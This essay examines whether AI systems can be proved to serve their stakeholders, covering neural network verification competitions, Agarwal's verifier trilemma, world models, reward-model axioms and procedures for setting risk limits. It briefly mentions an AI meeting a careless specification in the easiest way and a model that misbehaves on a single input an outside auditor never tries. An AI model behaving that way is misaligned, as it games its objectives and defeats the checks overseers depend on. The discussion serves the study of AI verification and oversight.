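A system also has to communicate with its stakeholders to learn what they want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages it takes for *N* agents, some human and some AI, to agree about *M* tasks. Each task has up to *D* possible states and a function, such as Ana's utility, that scores them from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely, and they exchange messages until their expected scores for each task differ by at most ε. The probability that they fail to reach agreement must be at most δ.

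Nayebi proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power need at most a constant times

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. *D* can be enormous, because a task described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes from it that no clever protocol can avoid the cost when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns.

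Much of the difficulty comes from the agents' different starting beliefs. An earlier result by Scott Aaronson shows that if two agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages needn't depend on *D*. Assistance games start the human and the robot with a shared prior, so they leave out the communication needed to reach one.

These results are weaker evidence against the claim about stakeholders than they may seem. Nayebi's framework requires Ana and Ben to agree with each other, whereas an aggregation rule only requires the system to learn what each of them wants. Nayebi also suggests that agreement may be feasible where designers can keep the number of states small, but a developer who promises to serve millions of people on any task they bring can't count on the number being small.

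### What a tolerance buys

The formula for the claim about stakeholders includes a tolerance ε, so a policy only has to come within ε of the best. This can make a proof much easier to find. Suppose the designers of the lottery stop their calculation early and choose B with probability 7/8 and C otherwise. Everyone then expects at least 4.75. With rough weights of 25 percent for Ana, 55 percent for Ben and 20 percent for Chen, the weighted averages are 4.85 for A, 4.80 for B and 4.95 for C. No lottery can therefore guarantee everyone more than 4.95, so the designers have proved that theirs is within 0.2 of the best. Any positive weights that add up to 1 give a valid upper limit, and better weights reduce the gap.

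Accepting a small error can also turn an endless planning problem into a finite one. Suppose a system earns between 0 and 1 point at each step, and each step counts 1 percent less than the one before. The system can earn at most 100 points, and everything after step 1,000 is worth less than 0.005 points in total. Designers who accept that much error can ignore those later steps. However, counting later steps for less also gives less weight to people who live later.

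How well a tolerance of ε protects any one person depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose a system serves a million people, the best policy gives each of them 10 points, and a developer proves that the system's total is within 0.1 percent of the best. That allows a loss of 10,000 points, enough to leave a thousand people with nothing. A tolerance on the minimum gives stronger protection. If the lowest expected utility is within 0.2 of the best possible minimum, nobody's expected utility is more than 0.2 below that minimum.

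## Proving it of a real AI system

Even if the designers have a specification that nobody disputes and a policy that meets it, they still have to prove that a physical system follows the policy and that the world responds as their model predicts. The first proof is difficult because most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer.

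### Why neural networks are hard to check

One of the simplest questions about a network is whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A method that answered it quickly for every such network could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

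Logic puzzles belong to this family, and a network can encode one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that do this. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds, so adding the outputs of one such unit per condition counts the failures. The inputs may also lie between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second sum, with a term for each input, to detect that. The term for *a* is *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1), which is zero only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1.

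The puzzle has a solution if some input makes both sums zero, so proving that no input does means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 100 letters has about 10³⁰ combinations to rule out. Running the network once is enough to confirm a solution, but, as with the planning problems in the last section, there may be no short proof that none exists.

But many particular networks can be checked in practice. One of the competition's benchmarks has 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, which could be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations. When researchers first checked these networks, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

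Proving things about computer programs in general is harder still. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, if a method could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly, it could also tell whether any program P eventually stops. We could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then sorts its list by insertion sort. The new program would sort correctly only if P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

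Rice's theorem doesn't conflict with the proof that insertion sort is correct, because it rules out a method that works for all programs, including deliberately obscure ones. A developer needs a proof for only one program, and can design the program to make the proof easier. A regulator could likewise reject any system submitted without a checkable proof. This would exclude some systems that would have behaved well, but every system it let through would meet the specification.

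### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal uses these results and an argument about evidence to claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once when alignment means behaving correctly over an open-ended range of inputs. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable verifier has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

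Agarwal's first theorem, which relies on the results of Katz and Rice, is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. The second is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. These are equivalent, since each rules out only a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable, so the second theorem matters only if its separate proof works.

Agarwal illustrates that proof with systems that take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and output 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 percent of inputs, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't. If a verifier tries the inputs 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, both systems output 1 every time. The verifier must certify both or reject both, so it will be wrong about one of them.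 Agarwal argues that the same thing can happen with any finite set of inputs, and that a fast verifier has time for only finitely many.

This assumes the verifier can use only the outputs it has observed. If it can also read the system's parameters, it can look up θ and compare it with 0.05. That takes one step and always gives the right answer, so a verifier in Agarwal's example can be sound, complete and tractable. The proof for insertion sort is another counterexample to the general argument, because it covers infinitely many lists without running the program on any.

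Even a verifier that sees only outputs can do much better than the example suggests. Given the input 0.05, the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. This single test gives the right verdict for every threshold except 0.05 itself. Agarwal also calculates that after *n* tests, the verifier may still have to reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine tests. But Agarwal sets the cutoff for alignment after the verifier has chosen its tests. In practice, the cutoff is part of the specification, so the designers can test exactly at that value.

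The second theorem does describe the position of an outside auditor who can only send questions to a company's model. The model might misbehave in response to one sentence that the auditor never tries. This is a good reason to give auditors access to the model's parameters, but it doesn't show that proof is impossible for people who have that access.

Agarwal also reports an experiment that uses interval bound propagation, a method that calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could have, one layer at a time. Suppose a network takes a number *x* from 0 to 1, one unit outputs *x*, another outputs 1 − *x*, and the network adds them. The sum is always 1. But the method treats each unit separately, and each can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it shows only that the sum is between 0 and 2. That isn't enough to prove that the sum stays at or below 1.5. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and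 checking each half makes the proof possible. In the lower half, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The upper half works the same way.

Agarwal trained a network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Without splitting, the verification method could certify a region covering 49 percent of the square, but for the whole square it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the second theorem, but the method uses the network's parameters, so the theorem's proof doesn't apply to it. The network may also actually output less than 0.5 somewhere in the square, since its accuracy on a grid of points was only 95 percent. A more thorough method could have checked this, because 32 units divide a square into at most 529 pieces and the output is linear on each piece, so its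 lowest value is at a corner of one of them.

Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly cover the language models that companies deploy, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are far too many, since even 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. Only the trilemma's NP-completeness result remains, and it concerns methods that have to work for every network. Agarwal is still right that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which inputs it covers and which of the three properties it gives up.

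### How large a network people can verify

The best verifiers use branch and bound. They split a question into cases, as in the example with two units, and calculate tighter limits than simple intervals provide. Their developers compare them at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved that 1,982 properties hold and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on five of the benchmarks:

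| What the networks do | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict when aircraft parts will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Sort images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
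| Generate road scenes and judge distances in them | 500,000 to 68 million | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but difficulty also depends on the type of network and the property being proved. For image classifiers, that property is usually robustness, meaning that no small change to the pixels changes the answer. A proof typically covers one image and the tiny variations around it. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers because the designers shrank them to make verification possible.

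Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but they usually lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One gets 83.5 percent of test images right, and for 66 percent, α,β-CROWN could prove that it stays right when each color value changes by up to 2/255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, gets 57 percent right, with proofs for 35 percent. Across all six networks, about 5 percent of the robustness questions were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

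One language benchmark tests whether a network recognizes when someone is asking if a chatbot is a machine, however they phrase it, because the chatbot may have a legal duty to admit that it is. The designers generated variations of each question, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. Competitors then had to prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly. Nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers, and a new phrasing might fall outside the box. The proof therefore covers only a small component, and people have to trust its link to what users type.

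The verifiers also make mistakes. The organizers recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A verifier can allow for rounding errors, and PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that treating such numbers as exact makes a proof's conclusions irrelevant.

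Hatfield-Dodds points out, though, that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for these tools to verify usefully. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly agree, and propose leaving the large network unverified behind a gatekeeper that would block any plan without a valid proof. This avoids having to verify the network, but only if the world model is good enough to show what each plan would do.

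### The dispute over world models

Some of the competition's benchmarks include a small world model. One benchmark describes the whole state of the world with two to six numbers. In another, which involves a drone, the benchmark's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof about that drone holds for the approximation.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that designers who use a world model still have to show that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Other critics add that engineers prove things about symbols rather than physical events. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to look for bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely.

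Supporters reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. Suppose a system heats Ana's apartment and must never let it fall below 16 degrees. Engineers have found that the apartment cools by at most 2 degrees an hour with the heating off, and doesn't cool at all with it on. The system checks the temperature every hour and turns on the heating if it is below 18. If the apartment starts at 16 or more, it can't fall below 16 as long as those limits hold, whatever the weather. The proof doesn't require a forecast, which also answers the objection that nobody can collect enough data about the starting state of the world.

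The limits can still be wrong. If Ana leaves a window open, the apartment might cool by 4 degrees in an hour. Ammann wants systems to compare what they observe with what the model allows, and to have a backup controller that can take over. The system would then detect the unexpected drop and turn on the heating, but the temperature could already be down to 14. More frequent checks would reduce the shortfall. Monitoring is therefore a useful addition to the proof, but it can't guarantee that the original requirement always holds.

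Critics also object that the most serious dangers are too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of our genetic material does. Supporters answer that the machine could make only sequences on a list that biologists have approved. This reply works because it replaces the claim that the products are safe with the narrower claim that the machine follows the list, which can be proved without a model of the human body. Whether the list is safe still depends on the biologists.

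Critics also ask how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Supporters suggest digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann treats this as an open problem, especially when the proof has to pass between organizations or some information must stay private.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Critics accept that AI will find proofs faster, but they think the main obstacle is building models, and that AI able to overcome that obstacle would arrive too late to make AI safe. Supporters expect AI to draft models and search for cases the models miss, while humans review the results. ARIA's programme is testing this approach, starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and unusually good prospects.

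### When the model has to predict welfare

The supporters' best arguments concern requirements like a minimum temperature, and they are much weaker when a system is supposed to serve people as well as possible. Cautious limits are enough to prove that something stays above a minimum, but proving that a policy is optimal requires comparing it with the alternatives. In the running example, policy A has a total utility of 20 and its closest rival, C, has 17. Suppose the model can predict each total only to within 4 points. A then provides at least 16, and C could provide as much as 21. The developer can prove that A is within 5 points of the best policy but not that it is the best. Errors that shifted every total equally wouldn't affect the comparison, but errors about how people react to different policies are unlikely to be equal.

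Monitoring is also harder. A thermometer would show within an hour that the heating model was wrong, but no instrument measures how well Ben's life is going. The system could ask him or observe what he does, but drawing conclusions from his answers or actions requires contested assumptions about preferences and well-being. Some effects, such as those of a child's schooling, take decades to appear.

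A backup controller needs a safe state to return to. For the apartment, turning on the heating is good enough, but a system that manages an economy may have no safe state, because doing nothing also helps some people and harms others. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but like other safety requirements, these would allow mediocre policies.

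Many supporters accept that their approach suits power grids and supply chains better than conversations or situations that depend on what particular people do. For models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann says verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness. A model of an economy can be free of contradictions and still wrongly predict who will lose their job.

A proof about welfare is still logically possible. Designers could define welfare as an index of income, health and housing, and assume that each policy's effect on it falls within a certain range. If the ranges were narrow enough, the designers could prove that one policy maximizes the index. The proof would apply to real people only if the index captured their interests and the assumed ranges were correct, and the critics reasonably doubt both.

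### Proofs written by AI

Mathematical proof used to be one of the most expensive parts of verification, and AI is making it much cheaper. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025) describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, three programming languages for which proof tools exist. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

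Because a short program can check a proof, Tegmark proposes that developers have their most powerful neural networks turn what they have learned into verified programs, and deploy those programs instead of the networks. Developers would then verify ordinary code rather than billions of parameters.

Hatfield-Dodds had raised two objections to plans like this a year earlier. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so some companies would go on deploying networks. He also thinks that a system restricted to giving advice wouldn't stay restricted for long, because anyone could write a short loop that queries it for the next action and executes it. Tegmark answers the first objection by conjecturing, without proof, that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. Even if he is right, each program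 needs a specification, and nobody has written one for many valuable tasks. For example, people can easily recognize a helpful reply to a grieving friend, but it is very hard to define one mathematically.

AI can also search for certificates. In the heating example, the certificate is the set of temperatures from 16 degrees up, because an apartment that starts at 16 degrees or warmer is still at 16 or warmer an hour later. For a power grid, the set might be too complicated for a person to write down. Ammann proposes training a neural network to represent it and having a small, trusted program check the result. This still requires verifying a neural network, but developers can keep that network small and design it for the purpose.

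Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by Anthropic. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers. But the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply a proof when they report that a property holds, so anyone who relies on such an answer has to trust the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs eventually, which would let a much simpler program check the answers.

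As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification account for more of the remaining risk. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases. An AI may satisfy a careless specification in the easiest way, like the sorting program that always returns an empty list. If AI systems also write the specifications, people will have to review them at least as carefully as they once reviewed code.

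Proofs that are easy to produce could help people examine the choices behind a claim of optimality. Designers could find all the weights for which policy A is best, rather than proving only that it is best when everyone has equal weight. But a developer who already prefers policy B could use the same tools to look for weights that favor it, such as a large enough weight for Ben, and then publish a correct proof that B is optimal.

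## Weaker claims that can be proved

A developer that can't prove a system serves everyone as well as possible may still be able to prove that the rule for combining interests has a certain property, that a particular harm stays below a limit, or that the developer followed the procedure it announced. These narrower claims are easier to prove, but a stakeholder can still have good reason to object to the result.

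### Axioms for AI systems

An axiom is a property that designers require of an aggregation rule, such as Arrow's independence condition. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whole AI systems against axioms. It treats a system as a function that takes a user's request and the stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an output. Its example is a chatbot that helps school students find a degree. Education authorities want the chatbot to cover public and private institutions, parents want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want a prominent place in its answers.

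Their axioms include:

- Anonymity: the output doesn't depend on which stakeholder has which preferences.
- Participation: no stakeholder does worse by stating their preferences than by staying silent.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one possible output to another, the system doesn't produce the other.

The proofs can be short for a simple rule, such as picking the policy with the highest total utility. This rule satisfies anonymity because the order of addition doesn't matter, and unanimity because a policy that everyone prefers has a higher total. It also satisfies participation, which means that nobody gets a worse result by taking part. Suppose that adding Ben's utilities changes the winner from A to B. A's total was at least as high as B's without him, so B can win only if Ben gets more utility from B.

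Other reasonable rules fail, including instant runoff. In the earlier example with 23 voters, it chose A, the last choice of the nine people who ranked the policies B, C, A. If four of those nine had stayed at home, B would have had the fewest first places and dropped out, and C would have beaten A by 11 to 8. The four prefer C to A, so they got a worse result by voting.

Nobody can write out such proofs for a large language model. Bachmann and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand perfect guarantees from such complex and partly random systems, and suggest counting violations instead, although this doesn't amount to a proof. To test participation, a tester could run the chatbot with and without one university's preferences and check whether stating them left the university worse off. To test unanimity, the tester could compare the chatbot's answer with the one it gives without any stakeholder's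 preferences. If everyone prefers the second answer, including their preferences left them all worse off.

Bachmann and colleagues also warn that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. Such a system satisfies participation too, since speaking up never changes the outcome. Anonymity may not be desirable when some people have much more at stake than others. A system can also satisfy all three axioms and still treat someone badly. Maximizing total utility satisfies them, but in the running example it selects A and leaves Ben with a utility of 1.

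### How training can overrule everyone

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to people's comparisons between answers. If the reward model could give each answer any score, this method would rank answers by a version of the Borda count, and so would satisfy unanimity (ranking one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it). But a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can then fail, even when the score is a weighted sum of features.

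Here is a small example of the problem:

| Answer | Length in words | Warmth (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 97 | 5 |

Ana and Chen value an extra word as much as an extra point of warmth. Ben wants fewer words and doesn't care about warmth. Answer 4 is 5 points warmer than answer 3 and 3 words shorter. All three prefer it, Ana and Chen because the added warmth outweighs the lost words, and Ben because it is shorter. Ana and Chen disagree with Ben on each of the other five pairs.

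Suppose each person compares every pair once and the developer fits the weights in the standard way, assuming that people choose in the Boltzmann pattern. The best fit gives a word about four times the weight of a point of warmth. Answer 4 loses more for being 3 words shorter than it gains for being warmer, so it scores below answer 3, although nobody prefers answer 3. The five disputed pairs differ much more in length and warmth, so they largely determine the weights. Answers 3 and 4 are so similar that putting them in the wrong order barely affects the fit.

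The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward model to rank every pair as the majority does whenever some set of weights would produce that ranking. Equal weights would produce it here. Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms can fail for a broad class of fitting methods that includes the standard one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that the result still holds once the value is corrected.

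A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that both axioms can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that unanimity can fail for some small neural networks. They recover unanimity for weighted sums by controlling the data. Every direction in which answers can differ has to appear equally often in the comparisons, and the distance between the two answers has to be the same in every pair, so that no pair counts for little because its answers are similar. They describe this setting as idealized, and majority consistency can fail even there.

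This failure can matter more when there are few voters, because large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theory to systems that judge answers by a few written principles, each treated as a voter. In such a system, a reward model could give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

Ge and colleagues avoid both failures with a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule provably satisfies both axioms if each person's own ranking follows from some set of weights.

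Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and keep the total of the corrections as small as possible. If majorities form a cycle, they discard enough majority comparisons to break it but keep all the unanimous ones. The corrected scores then satisfy the axioms as far as the cycles allow. But the corrections exist only for answers in the data, so for new answers the developer has only the weights, which don't come with a guarantee. In a test on real preferences, weights from a version of the method designed for new answers produced about 16 percent fewer violations than the standard method.

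Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model can violate an axiom even when the reward model used to train it satisfies that axiom. These axioms also protect only preferences shared by everyone, or at least by a majority, so a proof that the reward model satisfies them doesn't protect Ben if he is always outvoted.

### Limits on harm

Other claims concern what happens to people, but cover only the prevention of certain harms. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis is that there is a set of human-understandable features of the future such that, if all of them stay near zero, humanity will very probably be safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, and that technologies within the reach of science could very probably keep them there.

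Kolly and Segerie explain the idea with loud music. You can be confident that a concert won't damage your hearing as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music. The feature to keep at zero would be the number of decibels above 80. A list of such features for catastrophes would let stakeholders agree on safety without agreeing on what a good future would be.

A proof that the features stay near zero wouldn't prove the hypothesis. Whether the list of features is long enough is an empirical question, which people would have to judge before relying on the proof. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple is optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution is available. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky when the system has so much influence. Meeting a requirement also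 doesn't guarantee that people will be satisfied. A completely silent concert would stay below 80 decibels, but a music lover could still complain.

### Choosing one limit

Someone still has to choose what level of risk is acceptable. Ammann's programme at ARIA funds a project, *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, which studies how to combine people's conflicting views on this.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have to set a ceiling on the probability that an AI system causes a major blackout in any year. Ana wants 1 in 10,000, Ben wants 1 in 1,000 and Chen wants 1 in 100. If they use the median (the middle value), the ceiling is 1 in 1,000.

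With the median, nobody can gain by lying if each person prefers ceilings closer to their own. Ben already has the ceiling he wants. If Ana asks for 1 in a million, Ben's number is still in the middle. She can move the median only by asking for a ceiling looser than Ben's, which would take it further from what she wants. Chen, who wants a looser ceiling than Ben, can likewise move the median only by asking for a stricter one than Ben's. If the average were used instead, honest reports would give a ceiling of about 1 in 270, and Chen could raise it to the 1 in 100 Chen wants by asking for about 1 in 35. The median also removes the incentive to exaggerate in the earlier example, where a rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. The median is 6 whether that rater reports 3 or 0.

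Designers can move the result away from Ben's number by adding fixed ballots of their own before taking the median. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed that people still have no reason to lie under such a rule. If designers add two ballots for a ceiling of zero, the median of the five values is Ana's 1 in 10,000. Moulin also proved that every strategyproof rule works this way if it uses only people's ideal values and treats everyone alike. Designers can therefore prove that their rule is strategyproof, but they have to decide how cautious to make it.

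Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to set the thresholds that an AI system must meet before deployment. That seems sensible, but Ana could still object. The ceiling allows ten times the risk she considers acceptable, and it would be the same whether a blackout would inconvenience her or cut the power to her ventilator.

### Several limits at once

A real system poses more than one risk. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have to set ceilings for blackouts, data leaks and billing errors. Each wants a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for two of these risks and 10 in 1,000 for the third, because a looser limit there would allow a service they value. Each picks a different risk to loosen. The median ceiling is then 1 in 1,000 for every risk.

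If people judge a set of ceilings by its straight-line distance from their ideal, all three would prefer a ceiling of 4 in 1,000 for every risk to the medians. That alternative is about 7.3 thousandths from each person's ideal, while the medians are 9 thousandths away. Taking the median for each risk separately therefore violates unanimity, because everyone prefers the same alternative.

With several risks, the median rule is strategyproof only if people's views about one ceiling don't depend on the others. Otherwise, someone may have a reason to lie. Suppose there are two risks, and Ana mainly wants the ceilings to add up to 2 in 1,000, ideally with 1 for each risk. Ben wants 3 for the first and 0 for the second, while Chen wants 4 and 2. If everyone reports honestly, the medians are 3 and 1, for a total of 4. If Ana instead asks for 0 on the second risk, that median falls to 0 and the total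 falls to 3, which is closer to the 2 she wants.

Regulators face this problem when they decide whether a system's overall risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this step as underdeveloped for the most advanced AI systems. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on jointly choosing which risks to measure and setting their limits, and list it as an open problem.

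### Policies that people can accept

Another approach is to ask people which complete policies they would accept. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ARIA project, studies how to turn these answers into collective consent. Each person ranks the options and says which they find acceptable. The group withholds consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

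Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each accept any policy worth at least 3 to them. All three accept policies B and C. Only Ben rejects policy A, so A would pass under a rule that requires only a majority.

Dong and colleagues prefer a rule that they call the approval-weighted veto core. It divides the size of a group of objectors by the number of people who accept the option. Here Ben is the only objector to A and two people accept it, so the result is one-half. Ben can therefore block A if fewer than half of the options, counting A itself, are no better than A for him. A is his last choice of the three, so the share is one-third and he can block it. The more supporters an option has, the harder it is for a small group to block it, but a majority can block any option that all its members reject.

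The researchers tested their rules on 319 cases in which people had judged four AI-written answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these cases, majority approval accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked if its veto power had been proportional to its size. The approval-weighted rule never accepted such an answer. But the researchers assume that people report their views honestly. Their rules also produce a list of acceptable options, which is sometimes empty, and leave the final choice to someone else, so a proof that a policy is on the list doesn't show that it is the best one.

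*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) presents a method that requires everyone's acceptance. Goldberg is also on the ARIA project's team. The method proposes a lottery over the available options and asks people whether it meets their minimum standard. It works out a person's standard in detail only if that person says no, and then proposes another lottery. It ends with either a lottery that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists.

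Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each insist on an expected utility of at least 4.8. The earlier lottery satisfies all three, because it gives each of them about 4.82. If they insist on 5, no lottery can satisfy all three, which can be proved using the weights 19, 40 and 13. This proof is useful because the designers then know to look for a new policy instead of another mixture of the old ones.

This method needs no common scale, since each person compares the lottery only with their own standard. But when everyone has a veto, people have a reason to exaggerate what they need. If Ana and Chen would settle for 4, Ben could claim to need 5, and the only lottery everyone accepts would be one that always picks policy B. A person with modest standards may also end up with a policy that barely meets them, even if a much better one was available.

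### Proofs about procedure

A developer can also prove that it followed the procedure it announced. For the limit on blackouts, it could publish the three reports and let anyone check that 1 in 1,000 is the middle value. Larger votes need software, and researchers have used proof checkers to verify vote-counting programs. In 2015, Dirk Pattinson and Carsten Schürmann described verified programs that also output a certificate, which is a record of every step in the count that a separate program can check against the ballots.

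Ana would also want to know that the count included her report. The developer could publish all the reports in encrypted form and give her a way to find her own. Cryptographic methods can then prove that the total is correct without revealing what any one person said, which matters if an employer or a government might punish people for their answers. The developer could still invent extra people, so somebody has to compare the reports with a trustworthy list of stakeholders.

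The developer must then show that its proof concerns the system people are using. It can do this partly with a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. Finding two different files with the same hash is practically impossible, so if the verified model and the deployed model have the same hash, they are the same model. Even slight further training would change the hash, showing that the old proof no longer applies. The developer would still need tamper-resistant hardware to show that its computers are running that file. Ammann's programme is funding researchers in Birmingham and at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security to work on ways to verify the safety of AI systems while preserving privacy.

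People could easily mistake these proofs for something stronger. Suppose a company surveys a thousand of its customers, proves that it counted their answers correctly, and advertises a system that is "mathematically proven to serve everyone". The proof of the count is sound, but the survey left out everyone who isn't a customer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI safety claims. It argues that because society hasn't agreed on how much risk to accept from AI, developers can use the language of safety and verification to signal that they meet established standards while offering only "a veneer of safety".

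Defenders of procedural proofs can reply that a fair procedure is often the best available way to settle a disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls people's disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but notes that many institutions use voting as an acceptable way to resolve such disputes. People can accept an election result because they trust the count, even if they think the winner will serve them badly. A proof that the count was correct could give Ben the same kind of reason to accept a policy he dislikes.

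That reply is convincing only if Ben also has reason to accept the rule and the list of voters. In a democracy, he can campaign to change the rules and vote again in a few years. If a company chose both the rule and the voters, a correct count gives him much less reason to accept the outcome. The company can at least avoid misleading him by saying exactly what it has proved, for example, that the limit on blackouts is the median of the answers from a thousand named customers.
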